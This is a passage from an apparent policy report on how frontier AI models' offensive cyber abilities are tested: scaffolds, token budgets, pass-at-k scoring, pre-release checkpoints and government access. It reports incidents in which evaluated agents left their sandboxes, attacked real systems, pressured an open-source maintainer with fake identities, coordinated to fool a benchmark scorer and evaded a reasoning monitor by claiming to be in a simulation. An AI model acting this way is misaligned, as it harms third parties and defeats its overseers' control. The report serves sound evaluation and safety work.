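Developers have so far promised only some of these retests. Anthropic has committed to give government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It has also promised to share the new safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that its partners can test them independently. Neither promise clearly covers a classifier Anthropic loosens between releases, or a trusted-access tier it opens to more customers. The defence rule on reporting major manufacturing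 changes is broader than these promises.

A full red-teaming exercise after every classifier update would be too expensive. Developers could instead run the known jailbreaks and the fixed set of harmful requests automatically each time, and call in outside experts when the results worsen or the update permits a new type of task. They would also need to publish a dated record of changes to the safeguards, fallback models and access rules for outside readers to know whether a test result still describes the product on sale.

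## Scaffolding, tools and computing budget as part of the tested system

Safeguards affect whether a model will help with an attack. The scaffold, tools, token budget and number of attempts then help determine how far the attack gets. All of these can change the measured result, so they are part of the system under test.

### Why the same weights score differently

The scaffold runs the model's commands and also controls how much of the record of an attack the model can see. A long attack produces more text than a model can read at once, so many scaffolds use *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary. If the agent finds a password at step 6 and the summary omits it, the agent may get stuck when it needs the password at step 20.

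*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) measured how much the scaffold matters by running GPT-5 in three general-purpose coding agents on 104 web-hacking challenges. Each agent could spend up to $0.75 per challenge. Codex, OpenAI's own agent, solved 70 challenges on its first pass, compared with 58 for Pi and 57 for OpenCode. Codex also spent more than twice as much. Pi and OpenCode averaged less than 12 cents per challenge, so they probably lost more challenges by stopping early than by running out of money. Giving Codex extra security instructions didn't improve its score.

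The gap was wider in a study of a weaker model. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone et al., 2026) tested one mid-capability model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. The best two scaffolds solved 15 each and the worst solved 7. The worst scaffold had its own limits of $10 and 100 turns per run, so the study partly compares budgets. The paper also gives inconsistent solve counts for some scaffolds, so the exact ranking is doubtful.

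Evidence from ordinary programming, by contrast, suggests that the choice of scaffold affects token use more than success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. But Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed 40-fold.

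Considering the token budget makes these findings easier to reconcile. An inefficient scaffold may still complete a task when the budget is large, but under a tight cap, an agent that needs twice as many tokens will fail at tasks that a more efficient one completes. A scaffold comparison at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

Tools matter because an agent can't scan a network unless it has a scanner or can write one. Internet access is also a tool, and it was available in the July 2026 exercise at AISI in which a model attacked a real software project.

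The information in the prompt can affect results as much as the tools do. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 in Codex on real web applications and emulated company networks. Given only a starting address, the agent solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through a network. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The test with hints is closer to the situation of an attacker who has already studied the victim, so testers should report what they told the agent.

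### What more tokens bought on "The Last Ones"

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step corporate network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that more tokens would have improved it further.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model could complete the cyber range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who capped the budget at 10 million tokens would therefore have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

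More tokens didn't help on every range. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a second range that simulates an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones", but the first ever success on "Cooling Tower" suggests that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

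The two checkpoints also used the budget differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint's progress on "The Last Ones" levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average but short of all 32 steps. Giving that checkpoint more tokens in the same scaffold would probably add little, but a different scaffold might help.

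Smaller tasks show the effect of budget more precisely because testers can run many of them. AISI and Irregular each gave models far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

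AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds three points, the next three points take another 20 million tokens and the three after that take another 40 million. Large budgets are therefore an expensive way to improve a score, but a single run is still cheap. AISI paid about $10 per run on average at its 50-million-token limit, and always less than $60. Testing gets expensive because testers repeat many tasks many times, which an attacker with one target may not need to do.

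The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. As of May 2026, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is probably partly extrapolated. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

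### How far $36 goes

Attackers can adapt an agent as well as buy more tokens. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could gain by doing this with a small computing budget. They used the open-weight coding model Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) and let the attacker change five things.

| What the attacker changes | How it works | Useful with only one try at the target? |
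|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Start again from the beginning after each failure | No |
| Length of each attempt | Allow more rounds of commands and responses | Yes, but the agent can't undo its mistakes |
| Prompt | Have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure | No |
| Weights | Retrain the model on its own successful runs | Yes, if the attacker practises elsewhere first |
| Workflow | Have the model redesign the scaffold's sequence of steps | Yes, if the attacker practises elsewhere first |

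The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside expertise, so the measured gain could be attributed to the model. A real attacker would not have to follow this restriction.

The main comparison used 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a high-school competition and a computing budget of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Those eight hours cost less than $36. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the tasks in a single attempt. The best modification, rewriting the prompt after each failure, raised this to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%. It beat trying again with the same prompt.

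Part of this gain arises because the baseline had one attempt and the improved agent had several. The tasks were also easy, and the model was much weaker than those now available. The percentage therefore shouldn't carry over to a frontier model on a cyber range. But the study shows that a tester who keeps the scaffold, prompt and number of attempts fixed can miss improvements that almost any attacker could afford.

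### Three scaffolds a tester could use

| Scaffold | Comparability | Realism | Cost to testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own product | Poor across developers | High for customers, and for criminals who use the product as sold | Low |
| A simple standard harness | Good | Low for skilled attackers | Low |
| The best one a chosen attacker could build | Poor | High, if testers know enough about the attacker | High |

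The developer's own agent is the obvious choice for a test of the product. It also suits some threat tests, because a criminal with a paid account may use the agent that comes with it. Codex's strong results with GPT-5 show that such an agent can be hard to beat. But if GPT-5.5 in Codex outscores a Claude model in Claude Code, testers can't tell whether the model or the agent made the difference. An update to the agent can also change the score, so testers need to report the agent's version number as well as the model's.

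A simple scaffold makes it easier to compare models. AISI uses one, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, to track progress over time. It acknowledges that both choices lead it to underestimate what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons. For the range attacks, AISI kept the scaffold simple but raised the cap to 100 million tokens.

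A simple harness may also become more realistic as models improve. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a standard harness for automated penetration testing, observes that researchers have gradually replaced complex designs with simpler ones and better models. It cites evidence that more elaborate structure helps smaller models. If so, a simple harness will understate the capability of weak models more than that of strong ones and exaggerate the gap between them.

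Details of even a simple harness can affect a cyber test. One of the scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* kills any command after 30 seconds. Most code edits finish well within that limit, but scanning a large network or trying to crack a password might take longer.

For a threat test, the most realistic scaffold is the one the attacker would build. Testers have to guess what that scaffold would be, and they can always try another improvement. The cost can rise quickly. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran four scaffolds that shared findings, they solved 19 challenges for $5,480, while Codex alone solved 15 for $1,713. The same four scaffolds solved 17 without sharing, so it isn't clear that sharing helped.

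Testers who tune a scaffold should set some tasks aside for testing. Otherwise the scaffold may contain tricks that work only on the test tasks. Wei and colleagues, for example, improved their agent on 54 tasks and tested it on another 36.

A sensible compromise is to run every model in the simple harness, then build an attacker's scaffold for the models that come close to a dangerous threshold. Publishing both scores would show how much the attacker's scaffold helped. Dhakal and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone claiming a specialised hacking scaffold is better should first run a plain coding agent with the same model.

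### What pass-at-*k* assumes about retries

Testers often report *pass-at-k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, then

pass-at-*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a server on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails five times in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so it has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

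| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 97% |

The formula assumes that the attacker can start afresh each time, that failure has no consequences and that the attacker can recognise success. These assumptions suit a search for flaws in downloaded code much better than an attack on a live network, where a failed attempt may lock an account. Wei and colleagues therefore allow only one attempt when earlier actions have lasting effects on the target.

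An attacker who gets one attempt per company can still try many companies. With a 20% success rate against each of 50 similar companies, the attacker should expect about ten break-ins. The average success rate is the relevant figure for that kind of campaign, while pass-at-*k* suits an attacker who can keep trying one particular target.

The formula can also give misleading results when testers apply it to a success rate averaged across many tasks. In the study by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex solved 70 of 104 challenges on each of two passes. If every challenge had been equally likely to be solved, Codex should have solved about 93 different challenges across the two passes. It solved 81, because it tended to fail the same ones again. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 20% and a pass-at-5 of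 20%. Testers should therefore calculate pass-at-*k* for each task and then average the results.

### One success in sixteen

OpenAI uses a generous version of this scoring for its internal cyber range. It runs each scenario 16 times and counts it as passed if the model succeeds at least once. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, which OpenAI reports as a combined pass rate of 93.33%.

The model's average success rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 93%. It would be about 6% if the model succeeded once in each of the 14 scenarios it passed (14 of 240 trials), and 93% if it succeeded every time in those 14. The pass rate doesn't show where in that range the model falls, which would matter a great deal to an attacker with a single attempt.

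Other tests of GPT-5.5 show how large the gap can be between the share of scenarios a model solves at least once and its average success rate. Irregular found that the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, but succeeded in only 26% of attempts on average. In results OpenAI published in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and OpenAI's rule would count that as a pass. AISI reported three successes in ten attempts the following month.

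OpenAI's rule makes sense as a check on whether a model can complete an attack at all. A single success may be enough to justify stronger safeguards, and averaging could hide it. But 16 failures don't rule out the ability, because a model with a 10% chance of succeeding in each trial would fail all 16 about 19% of the time. Bad luck could explain why GPT-5.4 failed a firewall scenario that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had passed.

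For CVE-Bench, a test of flaws in web applications, OpenAI instead reports the average success rate for a single attempt, measured over three runs. It wants to measure the model's consistency, which affects both the cost of finding flaws and the chance of avoiding defenders who watch for repeated attempts. Publishing the number of successes alongside each pass on the cyber range would show readers how consistent the model is there too.

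### A budget for a particular attacker

The ransomware gang in the earlier invented example uses about 20 million tokens on each victim. AISI's results at 100 million tokens probably overstate what this gang could do to a network like "The Last Ones", since no model completed that range with fewer than 30 million.

Testers can set a token budget by dividing what the attacker would spend on one target by the price the attacker pays per token. For example, a richer gang that would spend $600 on a victim and pays an average of $6 per million tokens could afford 100 million tokens. An attacker who uses stolen accounts pays nothing for tokens, so the limit might be how long the accounts last. For a state running stolen weights, the limit might be the number of chips available or the time before the victim notices.

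Testers then have to decide how the attacker would divide the budget. The richer gang could make one attempt of 100 million tokens or five of 20 million. On "The Last Ones", all five short attempts would probably fail, because each would start again from the beginning. On small, separate challenges, five short attempts might do better than one long one. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern outside cyber, where splitting the budget helped much more with written questions than with long software tasks.

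One set of long runs can cover several attackers. If testers record how many tokens the agent had used at each success, they can calculate

*S*(*B*) = the share of attempts that succeeded within *B* tokens

They can then read off the result at 20 million tokens for the poorer gang and at 100 million for the richer one. This is only approximate, because an agent told it has 20 million tokens may work differently from one told it has 100 million.

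Irregular has proposed another useful figure, *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If two of ten $50 attempts succeed, the cost per success is $250. AISI suggests calculating this at several budgets, because it tends to be high when runs stop too soon, fall as the budget grows, and rise again when more money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable one for a criminal seeking profit. An attacker determined to break into a particular ministry might spend far more.

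*S*(*B*) can't fall as *B* increases, since an attempt that succeeded within 10 million tokens also succeeded within 50 million. A score at an arbitrary cap is therefore a lower bound on what the same configuration could achieve with more tokens. The gap could be large if the curve is still climbing at the cap, as Mythos Preview's was, but more tokens alone will probably change little if the curve flattened well before the cap.

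The bound applies only to the tested task and set-up, and the networks in AISI's ranges have no active defenders. AISI also told agents in its cyber tests when they had completed the task, whereas real attackers sometimes have to work that out themselves. With only ten attempts, the measured score can also exceed the true one by chance.

Many readers can't make these adjustments because they don't know the cap. When McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of results on benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, 42 gave no token limit. Testers should publish the limit in both tokens and dollars. They should also give the date, because prices tend to fall and a gang may be able to afford next year what only a state would spend this year.

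## What a test configuration shows about a model's behaviour

A bigger token budget or a better scaffold helps testers measure how far an agent can get when told to attack. Testers may also want to know what the agent does without being asked, such as leaving the practice network to attack someone else's systems. A configuration suited to measuring the first can make findings about the second unreliable.

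### Ability and behaviour

*Ability* is what a model can do when someone directs it, and *behaviour*, as used here, is what it does unasked. *Investigating models for misalignment* (AISI, November 2025) describes behaviour as much harder to test than ability, because testers have to establish whether a model will actually misbehave when it gets the chance.

To measure ability, testers remove anything that might limit the model. If they test behaviour with the same setup, they may have removed the parts that would have kept the agent within bounds. They can also infer little from a single bad act about how often the model would do the same in normal use.

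How much this matters depends on the layer. Switching off a classifier mainly affects whether anything stops a bad action. Removing the system prompt or training away the refusals can change which actions the model attempts. If testers train Heron 3, the invented model from earlier, to comply with every harmful request and it then attacks a stranger, they can't tell whether the launch version would have done so.

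### AISI's July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

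In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would overstep, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The other five models had no identified incidents in the remaining 44 runs, but this doesn't show that they wouldn't overstep. With about nine runs each, a model that oversteps 10% of the time would have a 39% chance of no incidents.

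### Whether the result applies to the product

AISI correctly states that the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested. For some products and some tasks, this means the incident shows little about how the products people use behave, but that conclusion does not hold in general.

AISI had switched off the classifiers but left the trained model intact, including its refusals. Some of the refusal training seems to have worked, since Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that Mythos 5's internal guardrails sometimes held it back from more extensive hacking. The agent therefore attacked the open-source project despite whatever restraint Anthropic had trained into it.

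Vetted defenders also use Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, so AISI's test resembled a real product in that respect. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier likewise removes the system-level guardrails from Sol. AISI's configuration still differed from the defenders' version of Mythos 5 in its scaffold, task and instructions, but a security firm could recreate much of it by giving Mythos 5 an authorised penetration test, connecting it to the internet and leaving it to work overnight.

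The public product, Claude Fable 5, is further from what AISI tested. Anthropic studied three similar incidents in depth and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the attacks. An ordinary customer who sets Fable 5 a hacking challenge is therefore unlikely to see it go on to attack a stranger.

Cyber classifiers are designed to detect hacking, however, and the underlying fault may be broader. Anthropic attributes the incidents it studied partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It had seen a milder form in a business exercise, where Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. A cyber classifier is not designed to detect price-fixing. Still, Anthropic thinks the reckless behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

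Faults in AISI's test also contributed to the agents' overstepping. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. These faults make the test less representative of well-specified work, but they can't fully explain the result, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Customers also often give agents vague instructions and impossible tasks, usually without checking whether a solution exists.

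### Replaying the incidents

Testers can separate the model's contribution to an incident from the configuration's by replaying the incident with one thing changed. Anthropic did this with its own incidents, which happened in exercises that an outside partner built.

The prompts in these exercises told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

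Anthropic at first largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its view after editing the transcript and rerunning the model from selected points. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

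Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. In its incident, it recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident but not the Mythos 5 one, even though the two test configurations had much the same flaw.

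Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. The 30% might therefore overstate how often they would take such an action against a real target, though it might not if they are too ready to decide that a real system is simulated.

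Newer models don't always behave better. In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the same month as AISI's incident, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents try to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI had given the agents no direct internet access and intended each to work alone. But the agents found flaws in a shared software service and used the service to reach the internet and exchange messages.

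METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them.

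METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that no customer has used, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. As far as METR could establish, neither model was a helpful-only version.

OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers for the test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) also described both models as having "reduced cyber refusals". This may just mean that the classifiers were off, or it may mean that OpenAI had used a reduced-refusal checkpoint. If only the classifiers were off, the agents running Sol had the same weights as the public product, so their conduct is direct evidence about the model customers use. Their conduct is weaker evidence if OpenAI used a reduced-refusal checkpoint.

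OpenAI says the agents also lacked the production system prompts and auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier commands before they run. After the incident, the company built a test to measure how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the production harness and system prompt instead of the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research models could cut that rate by more than 99%.

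That effect is far larger than the effect of scaffold choice on GPT-5's hacking scores in the study by Dhakal and colleagues. A tester who uses a plain harness may therefore get a reasonable estimate of a product's hacking skill but a very bad estimate of how often it oversteps.

Even a hundredfold reduction wouldn't make the product safe at this scale. It would have left about a dozen of the 1,200 agents on the message board, and METR traces the main board to a single agent.

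Two settings that suit an ability test probably made the behaviour worse. To find the models' maximum ability, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. The benchmark also contained tasks that may be impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

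Unlike AISI, OpenAI gave its agents an explicit limit. It instructed each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. Better instructions are worth having, but on this evidence testers can't rely on them to contain an agent.

METR's investigators couldn't run the research model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. They warn that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of the investigation, so the hundredfold figure comes only from OpenAI.

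### An evaluation as a fielded configuration

OpenAI stresses that the test settings did not reflect its production environments. This made no difference to Hugging Face, because the agents still ran code on its production servers. The AISI and Anthropic incidents also began in tests, although the agents got online in different ways.

| | AISI | Anthropic's partner | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that overstepped | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early Opus 4.6 and an internal research model | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
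| Internet access | On by choice | On by mistake | Off, but agents broke through |
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Limits in the instructions | No ban on using the internet against real people | No list of systems in scope | One permitted vulnerability |

A model used only inside its developer is in effect fielded when staff first give it real work. These incidents suggest also treating an evaluation as fielded if the agent can reach real systems, including by breaking out. It is fielded only in a limited sense, since nobody depends on the agent's work. But evaluators who want to know whether the agent will harm someone during the test need to examine the evaluation setup itself, with its missing safeguards and shared services. Results from the deployed product would be the wrong evidence, and probably too reassuring. AISI similarly warns of harm from capable agents going beyond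 their authorised scope in "an internal research or privileged-access setting".

Testers remove safeguards to measure a model's capability, but to do this safely they first need some idea of how the model behaves without safeguards. They could begin with a small, fully sealed trial that includes an impossible task and a few decoy third parties, then watch whether the agent gives up, asks for help or targets the decoys. Anthropic had never run a cyber exercise with both mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added tests of this kind to its pre-release checks.

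A short trial won't reveal all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before widening the model's internal use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use.

Monitoring therefore has to cover evaluations too. OpenAI already had monitors reading the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not use them on these cyber evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company now requires this monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools.

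Reasoning monitors can also fail. Anthropic found that its own reasoning monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to classify the incident as having no real consequences. Monitors that watched the agent's actions and could block them caught the same behaviour reliably.

### Containment and realism

After the incident, AISI began requiring testers to justify giving an agent internet access, which had been the default in its cyber tests. It is also building finer controls over what agents can reach, introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI plans its tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

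Checking that tasks are solvable makes the scores easier to interpret without making the test less realistic. Restricting internet access does make it less realistic, because a real attacker can look up a published exploit or download an obscure tool during an attack. An agent without those options may score below its true ability. Testers could give it a local store of approved tools instead, but the service that OpenAI's agents exploited supplied approved software packages. OpenAI has since removed that service from its research sandboxes.

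Live blocking can also distort an ability test, because it adds a safeguard that an attacker with stolen weights wouldn't face. As with refusals, testers should record blocked runs separately instead of counting them as failures, especially if the agent was pursuing a route that would have worked for a real attacker.

Containment makes behaviour even harder to test. An agent in a sealed network can't reach real people outside the test, so testers have to invent some, and the agent may work out that they are fake. During the AISI incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that the software platform it was using was probably real, but according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it still seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise. In April 2026, AISI reported that the open-source agent OpenClaw had identified the institute by name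 from inside a sandbox, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour tests whose scenarios the models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. A hacking exercise is harder to disguise, because an instruction to break into a server already suggests a test.

Testers can report which sites the agent could reach, what the monitor blocked and how many runs it interrupted. They could also estimate how much the restrictions lower the score by comparing an older, less dangerous model's results on the same range with open and with restricted internet access. The gap might be wider for a newer model that makes better use of the internet, but testers would have a measured figure to start from.

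## What government testers and developers have tested

OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI two versions of GPT-5.5 to test before releasing the model in April 2026. One was representative of the launch model, and the other refused fewer cyber requests. A tester with both can give them the same tasks and measure how much the refusals lower the score. OpenAI's summary of the results doesn't include that comparison, but it describes how CAISI's experts combined the two versions.

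### Two checkpoints of GPT-5.5

CAISI ran automated tests on GPT-5.5 and asked cyber experts to probe it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag challenges and on a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. The experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex on tasks such as finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets.

These experts worked with the launch version and switched to the reduced-refusal checkpoint when it refused. This saves expert time and resembles an attacker who has a jailbreak but doesn't need it for every request. However, the finding then applies to the two models used together, a combination no customer has.

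Suppose an expert asks ten questions while planning an attack. The launch checkpoint answers seven and refuses three, which the other checkpoint then answers. Even an excellent finished plan wouldn't show that an ordinary customer could have produced it. It also wouldn't show how the launch checkpoint would have answered those three questions after a jailbreak, because the two checkpoints may differ in skill as well as in what they refuse.

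Partial answers could have made GPT-5.5 look weaker than it is. An expert who gets a refusal knows to switch, but one who gets a deliberately limited answer may assume the model lacks the skill and not switch. If the experts had no reduced-refusal version of GPT-5.3-Codex, some of GPT-5.5's marginal improvement over it could also come from the switching. CAISI could resolve most of these doubts by publishing how often the experts switched and on which tasks.

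AISI's results for GPT-5.5 come with margins of error.

| AISI test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks, success in a single attempt | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 52.4% ± 19.2 |
| Expert-level tasks, at least one success in five attempts | 90.5% ± 12.9 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| 32-step corporate network attack | Completed once in 10 attempts | Never completed |

The five-attempt scores match 19 and 15 successes on a set of 21 tasks. If the set is that small, each task accounts for almost five percentage points, and a version that refused two tasks outright could score nearly ten points lower. OpenAI doesn't identify which checkpoint produced these scores. Refusals can't have lowered the 90.5% figure by much, since GPT-5.5 had at most two tasks left to solve, but they could have lowered the single-attempt score more.

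AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small company network from start to finish without human help. It limited this judgement to networks with weak security that the attacker has already entered.

OpenAI describes the launch checkpoint as representative but doesn't list how it differed from the released model. DOT&E would ask a weapons programme for that list. A small difference probably has little effect on a hacking score but can have a large effect on a test of safeguards. During safeguard testing, a configuration issue left AISI unable to verify OpenAI's final version.

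### Declaring a difference

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, about two weeks before the release. OpenAI reports that these checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio plans to rerun its evaluations on the deployed model and report any differences as needed.

The invented Gemini missile programme also declared which part differed and what would replace it. SecureBio's note doesn't include these details, so readers can't tell which results the difference might affect. But SecureBio's planned rerun on the released model makes up for much of this. SecureBio mainly needs access to that model, whereas a missile programme would need new missiles and more flights to repeat its test. Cyber testers could also commit to a rerun whenever they test a pre-release checkpoint.

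OpenAI says it generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where its extra computation could change the risk. It did not run Pro on its professional capture-the-flag challenges because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale.

GPT-5.5 Pro is worth testing separately from GPT-5.5. On a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 fell short of the 80% expert baseline once OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. The two use the same weights, but a computing setting put one below the baseline and the other above it. The same could happen with any cyber threshold that a model is close to reaching.

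The models that testers use for comparison can change too. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A "GPT-5.4" score in the GPT-5.5 card may therefore come from a slightly different model than the one customers first received under that name.

### What developers give CAISI

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

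According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards" so that it can thoroughly evaluate capabilities and risks that bear on national security. By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

The May statement shows that other evaluations have used arrangements like the one for GPT-5.5. But "reduced or removed safeguards" could mean a launch model with its classifiers off, a reduced-refusal checkpoint or a fully helpful-only model. The total of 40 evaluations doesn't show how many used each kind, or how many tested a product with its safeguards on.

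The agreements also cover assessments after release, when CAISI can examine the version that customers use. This could show whether a pre-release checkpoint was a good stand-in. The agreements allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from across government take part. This could help testers set up the attacker configurations discussed earlier, because intelligence agencies may know what scaffolds and budgets a hostile state uses. The public may never see the results of a classified test, though.

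DOT&E must approve a weapon's test plan before testing starts, but CAISI depends on what developers supply. NIST says CAISI's agreements with developers support voluntary product improvements, so a developer may not have to act on a finding it dislikes.

CAISI doesn't need a special version from the developer when a model's weights are public. For the Kimi K3 comparison described earlier, it tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards off. It could have retrained K3 on its own to find out what an attacker could do with a retrained version.

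### AISI's hardest range

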